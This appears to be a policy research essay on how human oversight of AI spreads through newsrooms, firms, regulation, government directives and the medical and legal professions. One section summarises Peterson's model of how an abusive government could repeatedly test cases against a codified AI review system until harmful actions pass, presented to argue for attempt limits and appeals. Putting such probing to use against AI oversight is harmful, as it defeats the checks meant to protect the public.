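For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, the journalist Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries in 2026. Almost every newsroom still regarded human oversight as the main safeguard for AI-generated content. Several of these newsrooms, including the BBC, Der Spiegel and the Finnish broadcaster YLE, had policies among the 52 from 2023. At least in what managers tell interviewers, then, the principle has lasted through three years in which AI models improved greatly.

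How newsrooms organize oversight varies far more than the principle itself. Sharma found newsrooms where journalists use tools such as ChatGPT without a formal policy, often for lack of staff or money. Others rely on written principles, a committee drawn from several departments and a human in the loop. Some larger ones, such as the BBC, YLE and Czech Television, have appointed people whose whole job is responsible AI. All three are public broadcasters, which suggests that these jobs are spreading among a narrower group of organizations than the principle, though 20 interviews are too few to be sure. Studies of written policies miss newsrooms that have none, so they will always find more agreement than exists in the industry.

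Managers also described review as a growing burden. Annika Ruoranen, formerly YLE's responsible AI lead, said that it falls on middle managers who are already overloaded. Sannuta Raghu of the Indian news site Scroll said that staff get tired from closely checking AI-assisted copy when they would have been comfortable publishing similar work produced without AI. Scroll has responded by limiting how much AI-assisted output it expects staff to review. This choice is unusual because it gives up some of AI's speed to protect reviewers' attention.

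Some newsrooms are adding a check in which a person looks for patterns across all the generated output, as well as having people review single items. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, expected this kind of check to become more necessary. James Fletcher of the BBC gave the example of a translation tool that prefers male pronouns, a bias that people could detect across 10,000 articles but not in one. If newsrooms adopt this approach, their policies may stay alike in requiring human oversight while the work shifts from approving each article to reviewing results afterward.

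### Finance in Britain

McGee interviewed nine practitioners in UK finance in 2024. All of their firms used human oversight of AI, and the interviewees attributed this to regulation. This appears to be a clearer case of coercive pressure than journalism, where governments in most democracies hesitate to tell editors what to do.

Nine interviews are weak evidence. Even if they had come from nine randomly chosen firms, finding human oversight at all nine would be compatible with more than a quarter of firms having none. The interviews also included no firm without oversight for comparison, so they can't show whether regulation made the difference. The interviewees' explanation deserves some trust, since they know their own compliance departments. But people in a heavily regulated industry may name regulation out of habit, and few managers would tell an interviewer that they had copied a competitor.

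### Large companies in the United States

According to KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), 63% of large US organizations required human validation of AI agents' outputs in early 2026, up from 22% a year earlier. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Q2 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026), the share was 52%. The rise is probably real but hard to interpret, and the apparent drop from 63% to 52% may not have happened.

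KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that sells AI services, runs a quarterly survey of executives at US companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Its commercial interest in showing that companies are adopting agents and need help governing them is a reason to examine the survey's questions, not just its headline numbers.

In the first quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) asked 130 executives which measures their organizations planned to put in place for AI agents over the next 6 to 12 months. Only 11% of the organizations were deploying agents, so many executives were describing how they would supervise systems that they didn't yet use. They could evidently choose more than one measure, because the percentages add up to well over 100.

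KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025 lists two separate answers that involve a human in the loop. Executives who chose the stricter one were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human-in-the-loop oversight. Under the lighter one, a person validates the agent's outputs but does not oversee each action or decision. KPMG (2025) also published results for the second quarter.

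| Quarter | Stricter: human-in-the-loop oversight required | Lighter: outputs validated, actions not overseen |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 28% | 22% (probably) |
| Q2 2025 | 45% | 25% |
| Q3 2025 | 61% | 42% |
| Q1 2026 | – | 57% or 63% |
| Q2 2026 | – | 52% |

A dash marks a quarter for which KPMG's main results give no figure. The 22% can't be for the stricter answer, which was at 28% that quarter, but it fits the lighter one, which was at 25% three months later. KPMG's headline therefore seems to describe growth in the weaker form of oversight. For example, an AI customer-service agent might read a complaint, check the order, issue a refund and write to the customer. Under the lighter answer, an employee could read the letter after the refund had been issued. KPMG calls this "human-in-the-loop", even though the employee may not have approved any of the agent's actions.

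KPMG's two figures for early 2026 cover the same quarter. The press release gives 63%, while the slides in *AI Quarterly Q1 2026 Pulse Survey* (2026) give 57%. The slides use the same wording that KPMG used a quarter later for the 52%, so the like-for-like fall is five points, not eleven. With 237 executives in one quarter and 204 in the next, random samples would differ by about five points fairly often even if nothing had changed. An eleven-point fall would be harder to attribute to chance.

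The rise from 22% to 57% is much too large to be sampling error. But the share of organizations deploying agents rose from 11% to 54% over the same year, so part of the increase may come from companies that had started using agents and now had something to validate. Some companies may also have moved from the stricter form of oversight to the lighter one as they grew used to agents. Without a 2026 figure for the stricter answer, nobody outside KPMG can tell whether oversight was spreading or weakening.

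The survey is also rather noisy. KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026) reported that deployment of agents fell from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025, and it was 54% in the next survey. KPMG attributed the drop partly to executives adopting a stricter definition of an agent. If that definition can change so much in three months, their definition of human validation may not be stable either.

The companies have less in common in the details. In the second quarter of 2026, 47% of executives said that a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements would trigger an override of an AI output, and 43% named low confidence or quality scores. A third said that overrides happened case by case, without formal criteria. Responsibility for decisions made with AI also varied. 32% placed it with the chief executive or executive committee, 34% with another named senior executive and 14% with the head of a business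 unit. 43% listed human oversight skills among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. As in the newsrooms, there is more agreement on whether a person should check AI outputs than on who that person should be or when they should object.

There are also signs of regional differences. In KPMG's first global survey, of 2,110 leaders in 20 countries, US organizations leaned towards collaboration between people and AI, European ones towards putting people first, and those in Asia and the Pacific towards letting agents lead. If that pattern holds, companies may be growing more alike within regions while the regions remain different, much as the radio stations Greve studied formed local clusters.

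KPMG's published key findings for the third quarter of 2026 include no figure for human validation. They do show that 49% of organizations had defined high-risk situations in which agents may not decide on their own, up from 43% in the first quarter. The share building or deploying agents had reached 62%. Some companies may be replacing routine checks with rules that reserve certain decisions for people. If so, a lower validation figure would reflect a change in the form of oversight, and the human-authority norm could be stable or even strengthening.

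## What happens when laws and directives require human oversight?

The British finance practitioners McGee interviewed said their firms oversee AI because of regulation. Regulation may explain why a firm has a reviewer, but not what the reviewer does. Most laws on human oversight don't specify how many cases a person should check, how long a check should take or what should lead the person to disagree with the machine. Organizations usually fill in these details themselves, with help from their lawyers, consultants and software suppliers. If judges and inspectors then accept the common practice as good enough, the organizations have in effect set their own legal standard.

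### How employers came to define equal opportunity

This argument comes from research on US employment law, which is only an analogy for AI, though a close one. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but Congress didn't define discrimination or describe a compliant employer. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), a podcast episode about her work, she identified three features of a law that leave organizations to decide what compliance means: its terms are ambiguous, it regulates procedures more than results, and its enforcement is weak.

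In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman applied hazard models to a national survey of 346 organizations to estimate how quickly they created equal-opportunity offices and written rules against discrimination. Organizations close to government, such as public agencies, tended to create them sooner, as one would expect if they did so to satisfy an audience. Judges and inspectors can see such an office more easily than they can see fair treatment in thousands of hiring decisions.

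Advisers had their own reasons to recommend such structures. *Professional Construction of Law* (Edelman, Abraham and Erlanger, 1992) reviews articles about wrongful dismissal lawsuits in personnel and legal journals, and finds that they greatly exaggerated the threat to employers. A personnel manager who persuades the board that it faces legal danger gains staff and influence.

An employee who believes she lost a promotion because of her sex can use a grievance procedure, in which the personnel department hears her complaint much as a court would. *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger, 1999) compared the dates when organizations adopted these procedures with advice in personnel journals and federal court decisions. Personnel professionals promoted the procedures as protection against lawsuits before court decisions gave much support for that claim. Employers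 adopted the procedures, and judges then began to treat them as evidence of fair treatment.

In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers' anti-harassment procedures legal value in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Since those rulings, an employer can defend itself against some harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the means it offered. Edelman uses the term "endogeneity" for this loop, in which the meaning of a law comes from inside the organizations it regulates.

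Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When Organizations Rule*, studied how judges treated employers' structures, such as grievance procedures, in a stratified random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether a judge merely mentioned a structure, treated it as relevant to the case, or deferred to it, meaning the judge took its existence as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether it worked. All three became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little clout and when the case depended on something about the employer that no one could observe directly.

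The sample is large and covers 35 years, so the trend is probably real. It is harder to say how much harm deference did. Most disputes never lead to a judicial opinion, and employers' procedures may have improved while judges came to trust them more. Talking About Organizations notes that some courts held employers liable for discrimination despite their procedures.

When federal pressure for workplace equality eased after 1980, employers kept adopting hearings and grievance procedures, though more slowly. This complicates the prediction that a practice spread by coercion will shrink once the coercion stops. By then, personnel departments existed to run the procedures, and managers had come to expect them. Organizations may likewise keep a human reviewer of AI after the rule that created the post is gone, whether or not the review does any good.

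Deference is probably more likely with AI than in the employment cases. An employee who loses a promotion knows that it happened and may know who got the job, but a job applicant whom software ranked 400th may never learn that software was involved. The applicant is therefore less likely to bring a case that would make a judge examine how the reviewer works.

### The EU AI Act's two sets of duties

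The European Union's AI Act, published in 2024, is ambiguous about human oversight and mostly regulates procedures. Its oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or runs inside a medical device. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

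Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to a copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider identifies some measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must also enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

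The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the third hospital in the opening section, where the radiologist has enough time for each scan and the power to overrule the tool. But the requirement depends mostly on the word "necessary", which the Act doesn't define. activeMind.legal's *Article 26* includes a further paragraph that leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's measures.

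The supplier of the hospital's tool for reading head scans might write in its instructions that a qualified radiologist should review every positive result, and add an on-screen warning that the tool can be wrong. The hospital would then name a radiologist and send her on a course. Both organizations would have documents to show an inspector, but neither would have decided how many scans she can review properly in an hour. The supplier doesn't control the rota, and the hospital can say it followed the instructions.

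*Automation bias in the AI Act* examines this gap for automation bias. It concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that regulators will find it hard to enforce a duty to enable awareness of it. The point about context seems right, since a warning on the screen doesn't give an overloaded radiologist more time per scan.

The Act prescribes a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as when police match a face in a crowd against a list. With narrow exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it.

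Organizations are already interpreting the vaguer duties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked to document their human oversight tend to assume that pointing to an organizational chart is enough, and warns them that it isn't. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a survey, but it matches Edelman's account, in which employers offer a formal structure as proof and advisers then tell them what better proof would look like.

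### The delay, and who writes the standards

None of these high-risk duties applied yet in December 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to apply on 2 August. The regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. The hospital therefore has until August 2028 to comply for its scanning tool, but only until December 2027 for any AI it uses to rank applicants for nursing jobs.

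The same amendment weakened a related duty that already applied. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly. They now have to take measures to support its development. White & Case point out that this reduces a company's legal risk if a particular employee lacks the necessary knowledge. A company that can show a training programme is therefore in a stronger position than before, regardless of how much its reviewers learned from it.

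The delay was partly due to a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed the deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for providers, while the rest were still being developed.

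Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, a system that conforms to it is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. In Edelman's research, judges took decades to start deferring to what employers had built. The AI Act includes deference to a written standard from the beginning, and people from the regulated companies sit on the committees that write it. This isn't necessarily bad, since the Commission assesses a standard before listing it, regulators can rebut the presumption, and a good standard could specify the reviewer's time and authority far better than the Act does. Much will depend on whether the standard on human oversight covers working conditions or only documents. Voluntary standards raise a similar question, though they lack the force of law.

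The delay may also help researchers distinguish the pressures behind oversight, much as a repeal would. If oversight spending stalled after July 2026 at firms with high-risk systems but not at similar firms outside the Act's scope, that would be good evidence of coercive pressure. Spending could also stall at firms that had finished preparing early, so researchers would need data from before the summer.

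### Rules that reward having a reviewer

Some laws give organizations a benefit for involving a person. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The Reuters Institute reports that they are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it.

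There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since a newspaper that has checked an article and takes responsibility for it should perhaps not have to label it like an unread chatbot answer. But the exemption changes newsrooms' incentives. In 2023 most newsroom AI policies promised both human supervision and disclosure. Article 50 lets supervision replace disclosure, so an editor who fears that a label would put readers off can avoid it by having someone review the text, and has reason to choose the least demanding review that qualifies.

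Veronika Macurova Krizova, the lawyer responsible for AI at Czech Television, took part in the working groups on the EU's code of practice for transparency of AI-generated content. She has doubts about how the exemption will work in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the Reuters Institute, describing how a journalist can get an almost finished article in a few small steps. A regulator who asked for proof of review would probably see an editor's name and a time of approval whether or not the editor had opened the sources.

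European data protection law offers a similar incentive, but the EU's Court of Justice has resisted it. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to excuse any organization that puts a person at the end of the process. In 2023 the court ruled on the credit scores that the German agency SCHUFA sells to lenders, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court looked at how much the score influenced the outcome, not at whether a bank employee formally made the final decision. Judicial deference is therefore only a tendency, and a court can break the loop by examining the facts.

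### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to hire or promote to have an independent auditor test it for bias by race and sex every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Employers decide for themselves whether a person's role in the process exempts them from the law.

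The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. An employer might use software to score 5,000 applicants, then have a recruiter consider each score alongside the CV and cover letter. If the employer believes that the score never outweighs the CV, it can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and it doesn't have to report that conclusion to anyone.

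Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The researchers don't conclude that the other employers broke the law, because some didn't use such tools and others used them but considered themselves out of scope. They call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no documents can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

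Nearly all the impact ratios in the audits that employers did publish were above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Ratios below 0.8 are a common warning sign in US discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that its recruiters rather than its software made the decisions.

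An audit by the New York State Comptroller (2025), *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, later found that the city had done little to check compliance. The city department in charge received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, and 75% of the auditors' test calls about the tools to the city's hotline were misrouted. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance.

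The 17 cases are only potential violations, because the auditors, like the students, had trouble establishing which companies the law covers. Still, the gap between one and 17 is too large for borderline cases to explain. The law has all the features Edelman describes: a vague scope, a procedural duty, and an enforcer that waits for complaints from people who mostly don't know that a tool ranked them.

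In the New York case, human oversight can also weaken protection for applicants, because the law requires less scrutiny of the software when a person is involved. If the recruiter usually follows the score, applicants lose the audit and gain little from the recruiter's involvement.

### A stricter rule for health insurers

US health insurers have to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they pay for it, and under state laws doctors have long been expected to make the refusals. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna met this expectation by having company doctors sign refusals in batches, after software had flagged claims where the diagnosis didn't match an approved list. Over two months in 2022 the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the criticism and described the system as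 a simple way to speed up payment decisions.

California responded to the spread of such tools with a more detailed rule, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. It bars AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make those decisions, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Regulators may also inspect the tools. Arizona's version, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to exercise independent medical judgment and not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

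These laws leave less for insurers to define than the AI Act does. An insurer can't avoid them by arguing that the software only assisted, because a person must make every refusal. The laws also list what that person must consider, so an inspector can check, for example, whether the doctor opened the patient's record before refusing. A Cigna doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could hardly have weighed the patient's history.

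The laws also require a person only where a mistake would deprive the patient of care, so software can still approve requests. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests and the software approves 8,500, its doctors have only 1,500 left to review and can spend several times as long on each. This focuses their attention where it matters, but a patient could be wrongly denied care if a doctor assumes a request is weak because the software didn't approve it.

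California's law doesn't set a minimum time per case, and insurers could comply by using a template that mentions the patient's history in every letter. The law's effect on wrongful refusals will therefore depend on whether regulators compare doctors' decisions with logs of what the doctors read.

### Government agencies under directives

Government agencies are the clearest case of coercive pressure because they depend on legislatures for money and on the current government for instructions. They don't lose customers to rivals, so competition can't explain much of what they do. Governments have given their instructions in very different forms.

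| Instrument | Which uses it covers | What role people must have |
|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-24-10 (March 2024) | Uses that affect people's rights or safety | Extra oversight of significant decisions; human consideration of complaints; a human alternative where practicable |
| US memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | "High-impact" uses | Oversight suited to the use; human review and appeal where appropriate |
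| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Systems that support or replace an official's judgment | A person makes the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels |
| Dutch algorithm register (2022) | Algorithms that agencies choose to publish | None; agencies describe the human role |

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued the first memorandum under President Biden and replaced it under President Trump. The replacement dropped the general provision for people to opt out of AI in favour of a human alternative. It kept much of the rest, including testing, impact assessments, training and human oversight, although the Trump administration had revoked Biden's main order on AI on its first day. It also closed a loophole like New York's, because a use can count as high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Human oversight was evidently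 uncontroversial enough to survive a sharp change of government, at least as a written requirement.

Agencies have complied more slowly than the wording of the directives suggests. The first government-wide inventory under the 2024 memorandum, published that December, listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, 227 of which agencies classed as affecting rights or safety. Most of these had received up to a year of extra time to put the required practices in place. Before the extra year was over, the 2025 memorandum set a new deadline of April 2026, so an agency with an extension could move to the new deadline without having missed the old one.

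Agencies can also apply for a waiver instead of an extension. A chief AI officer may excuse a use from a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget and publish a summary. A waiver is more honest than null compliance, since outsiders can see that the agency is not following the practice. But the official who grants the waiver works for the agency that wants it. Inventories also don't show whether the oversight they record is any good. An entry can list human review of the output without showing how often the reviewer disagrees. This is the main weakness discussed in Ben Green's critique of such policies.

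Canada's directive is more exact. An agency answers a questionnaire about its system, which is scored as a percentage of the maximum. Scores up to 25% put a system at level I, up to 50% at level II, up to 75% at level III and anything higher at level IV. Systems at levels I and II may make decisions without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, where the effects are serious and hard to reverse, people must intervene at specific points and a person must make the final decision.

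The score also depends on what the agency does to reduce risk. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the agency deducts 15% from its score. A system with a raw score of 55% would be at level III, where a person must make every final decision. The deduction would lower it to level II, where the agency could automate the decision completely. An agency can therefore avoid human review by documenting its safeguards well. This may be sensible if consultation, testing and appeals protect people better than a tired official would, but it also gives an understaffed agency a reason to choose answers that lower its score.

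The Netherlands turned to public disclosure after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and the government resigned in 2021. The authority had used a model to select applications for checking. Officials reviewed the cases it flagged, but according to *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021), they received no information about why an application had a high risk score. Without that information, they could hardly have corrected the model. Agencies now describe their algorithms in a national register, including how people intervene. Journalists and citizens can read the entries and compare agencies, but an agency can meet the register's format by stating that an employee always makes the final decision, which would also have been true of the benefits model.

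### When the government changes

Rules like these assume that the government wants its agencies to follow the law. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) asks what happens if a later government wants to abuse the rules. Before officials can use AI in decisions they may have to defend in court, they have to turn its uncertain outputs into thresholds, exceptions, reasons and records. This makes present violations easier to find, but it also creates a stable line between actions that pass review and actions that get flagged, which Peterson calls the alignment surface. A new leader's staff inherit that line and can study it.

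Peterson gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary bureaucracy, many officials would have to interpret the rules selectively and write consistent justifications. Some would refuse, make mistakes or talk to journalists. If the agency relies on a language model for its reviews, the leader inherits "a far more obedient and legible compliance agent". Staff can submit a case, see whether it passes, revise it and try again.

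The model has three main quantities. Scale, x, is the share of official activity that goes through AI-assisted review. Codification, s, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how standardized and repeatable the review is. Safeguards, r, include limits on how many attempts officials can make, separation between those who test cases and those who act on them, and fast appeals. The probability that an abusive government finds a harmful action that passes review is:

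p = 1 − exp(−(μ0 + η·x·s))

μ0 is the vulnerability that would exist without AI, and η measures how much vulnerability the standardized process adds. Stronger safeguards reduce both. The effects of scale and codification multiply because a predictable review process is more useful to an abuser when it covers more decisions.

In a hypothetical example, μ0 is 0.05 and η is 0.8. If an agency sends a quarter of its work through a loosely standardized process (s = 0.4), p is about 12%. If it sends three quarters through a tightly standardized process (s = 0.8), p rises to about 41%. Safeguards that halve η would then lower p to about 25%.

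An agency is likely to use AI for a larger share of its cases because of its budget. In Peterson's model, the share of all cases that goes to manual review can't exceed the agency's capacity for it. If the agency has enough staff to review 10% of its cases and uses AI for 20% of them, a person can look at half of the AI cases. If it expands AI to 80% without hiring anyone, a person can look at one in eight. To keep the process running, managers have to narrow the range of uncertain cases that go to a person and standardize the rest. The formal policy on human oversight can stay the same.

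More codification isn't always worse. Peterson also includes the probability of overt abuse, F0, such as plainly illegal orders that nobody stops, and combines it with p into a total probability of democratic failure under an autocratic leader:

F = 1 − (1 − F0) × exp(−(μ0 + η·x·s))

Early codification makes blatant violations visible, so F0 falls quickly. Later rounds add paperwork faster than enforcement, and the review process becomes easier to game. With the same invented values and three quarters of the work going through AI, raising s from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers total risk from about 73% to 66% if it cuts F0 from 70% to 60%. Raising s from 0.8 to 0.9 increases total risk from about 53% to 55% if it cuts F0 only from 20% to 18%. Peterson shows that, with diminishing returns of this kind, the effect of raising s on total risk changes direction at most once.

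These results come from a model whose quantities Peterson doesn't estimate from real agencies. The reversal depends on assuming that standardization helps insiders learn the system's limits faster than it helps courts and inspectors spot abuse. Peterson finds that better auditability reduces risk without this drawback when reforms can separate these two effects, for example by keeping full records for auditors while restricting who may run test cases. The results suggest that rules on government AI should limit repeated attempts and provide quick appeals as well as require records.

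The directives treat the reviewer as someone who catches the machine's errors, and they mostly leave out another benefit of human oversight that follows from the model. In Peterson's example, having many officials with some discretion also protects the public from the officials' superiors, because a leader has to persuade them one by one. A reviewer who may only confirm that a case meets the codified criteria offers much less of this protection, even if the reviewer is conscientious and the AI makes no mistakes.

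Peterson also expects the change to be hard to reverse. Temporary pressure to modernize, such as a budget crisis, can push an agency past the point where abuse becomes likely, and a later democratic government may undo only part of the change. One likely reason is that an agency can take just a day to restore the rule that a person decides, but may need years to hire and train new caseworkers if it has let the old ones go.

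## Can professions spread human oversight as a standard?

An agency that replaces its caseworkers with software loses people who know how to check a case. A profession makes this loss easier to repair because its members learn their skills outside any single employer. A hospital that stopped having radiologists review AI readings, and later regretted it, could hire radiologists who had kept up the skill elsewhere. This works only while other hospitals still employ radiologists and medical schools still train them.

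Professions seem to spread human oversight best when members can lose the right to practice, as doctors and lawyers can. Journalists, software engineers and the staff companies hire to govern AI mostly don't face that risk, and their standards depend more on what employers want.

### How a standard moves between employers

Staff carry professional standards from one employer to another, as when a new head of radiology brings a sign-off rule from her last hospital. Licensing makes this more reliable because hospitals may hire only licensed doctors, who have similar training. A written code also helps, because a radiologist can cite it when her manager asks her to work faster.

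The threat of professional discipline matters most when a radiologist refuses an order. Suppose a manager wants her to sign 100 readings an hour. If only her conscience forbids it, the manager can find another radiologist who will sign. But if every radiologist in the state could lose their licence for it, her replacement has the same reason to refuse, provided that somebody would notice the breach.

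### Medicine

The American Medical Association brings together more than 190 state and specialty medical societies. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. They also opposed insurers using AI in place of a physician's review when deciding what to cover. California law already has a similar requirement.

The AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (August 2026) makes physicians responsible for weighing the evidence, balancing risks and fitting decisions to each patient. It asks them to help decide which work they should lead, which work technology can safely support and where human oversight remains essential, but it doesn't ask them to keep every task they perform now. The AMA therefore leaves the form of oversight open but wants physicians to have a large say in choosing it.

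The AMA also decided in November 2025 to write model learning objectives on AI for medical schools and to expand continuing education for practising doctors. Students and trainees were already using AI tools, according to the resolution described in *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum* (2025). In 2026 the AMA added a case-based course on evaluating and overseeing AI.

This training can reach doctors whose employers have no rules on AI. In a 2026 AMA survey reported in JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, 81% of physicians used AI in their work, about double the share in 2023. Medical practices have been slower to write AI policies, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026). The training may help fill that gap, but nobody has yet shown that doctors who take it catch more AI errors.

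State medical boards can suspend a doctor's licence, which the AMA can't do. In 2024 the boards' national federation advised them that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. Patients can also sue, and hospitals can withdraw a doctor's permission to practise there. But boards rely heavily on complaints. If a radiologist signs an AI tool's reading without looking at the scan and the reading is correct, the patient has nothing to complain about. Boards are therefore more likely to punish a doctor for the rare unread scan that ends in injury than for habitually not reading scans.

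### Law

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, and state courts adopt their own versions. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies existing duties, such as competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, to the use of generative AI. The opinion requires lawyers to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. It also requires managers at law firms to set policies on AI and train their staff.

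The opinion doesn't always require a person to read everything. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not read them all if she has first read a smaller set herself and found the tool's summaries of those accurate. A profession can thus move from approving every output to testing the tool first, while remaining responsible for the result. This is a sensible way to save effort, although a test on ordinary contracts may reveal little about how the tool handles an unusual one.

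An ABA opinion is only advice, but courts and state disciplinary bodies can punish lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and defended the citations when questioned. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

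Later penalties were sometimes harsher. In November 2023 Colorado suspended a lawyer who filed invented cases and then blamed an intern. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from a case and referred them to the state bar, reasoning that fines were not deterring the practice. Some judges have also required lawyers to certify that a person checked any AI-generated text. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed a similar rule for all its cases but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected.

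These penalties have not stopped the errors. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected several hundred court decisions worldwide that dealt with material invented by AI. The decisions show that lawyers kept making the mistake after the *Mata* case had made headlines. They don't show that the standard has failed, because courts handle millions of filings and many of the people responsible were representing themselves, so no bar could discipline them.

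Court cases invented by AI are unusually easy to detect, because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up each citation and the judge can do the same in minutes. But a lawyer who lets AI choose the argument, without considering whether a better one exists, may file a brief with no false statements in it. Professional discipline that works for citations probably does much less to protect independent judgment, which is harder for an outsider to check.

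### Defending the public or defending the job

Doctors and lawyers also benefit from rules that require their involvement. The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for control over kinds of work, which he called jurisdictions. They claim jurisdictions in the workplace, before the public and in law, and new technology can create jurisdictions or take them away. Abbott wrote long before today's AI, but a tool that can diagnose patients clearly challenges doctors, whose authority rests on diagnosis.

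The AMA's campaign fits this account well. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March 2026 sought model laws to stop AI from replacing physicians and to prevent states from licensing AI "providers". The AMA's page on its licensing policy, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, has the answer "Not AI" in its headline. In a statement to a Senate committee, the AMA argued that nothing could substitute for physicians' expertise in judging AI tools. According to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*, delegates at the June 2026 meeting also opposed corporate arrangements that could give unlicensed owners control of medical practices. That policy is about who controls doctors' work, whether or not AI is involved.

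Critics think that human sign-off may already be harming patients, even though it benefits doctors. An article in *JAMA*, a journal the AMA itself publishes, argued in August 2026 that AI outperforms physicians at diagnosis, prescribing and managing chronic disease. According to eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, the article predicts that the gap will widen, partly because doctors who rely on AI lose skills. The article also argues that AI alone could do better than physicians using AI.

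The evidence behind this argument is substantial. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists studies in which AI did better than physicians in simulated examinations and on complex cases. Some of the models in those studies are already old, so today's probably do better. But in a written case the facts have already been collected, and few of these studies measure what a sign-off rule adds in a working hospital. Two of the *JAMA* article's three authors, a venture capitalist and the head of a health technology company, also have commercial interests in health AI. Since both sides have something to gain, pointing to self-interest can't settle the dispute.

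A profession's self-interest can preserve a useful check. Radiologists who fear replacement have a strong reason to collect and publicise an AI tool's mistakes, while the hospital and the supplier have reasons not to look for them. American firefighters similarly wanted civil service rules partly for their own job security, and the rules also made patronage harder.

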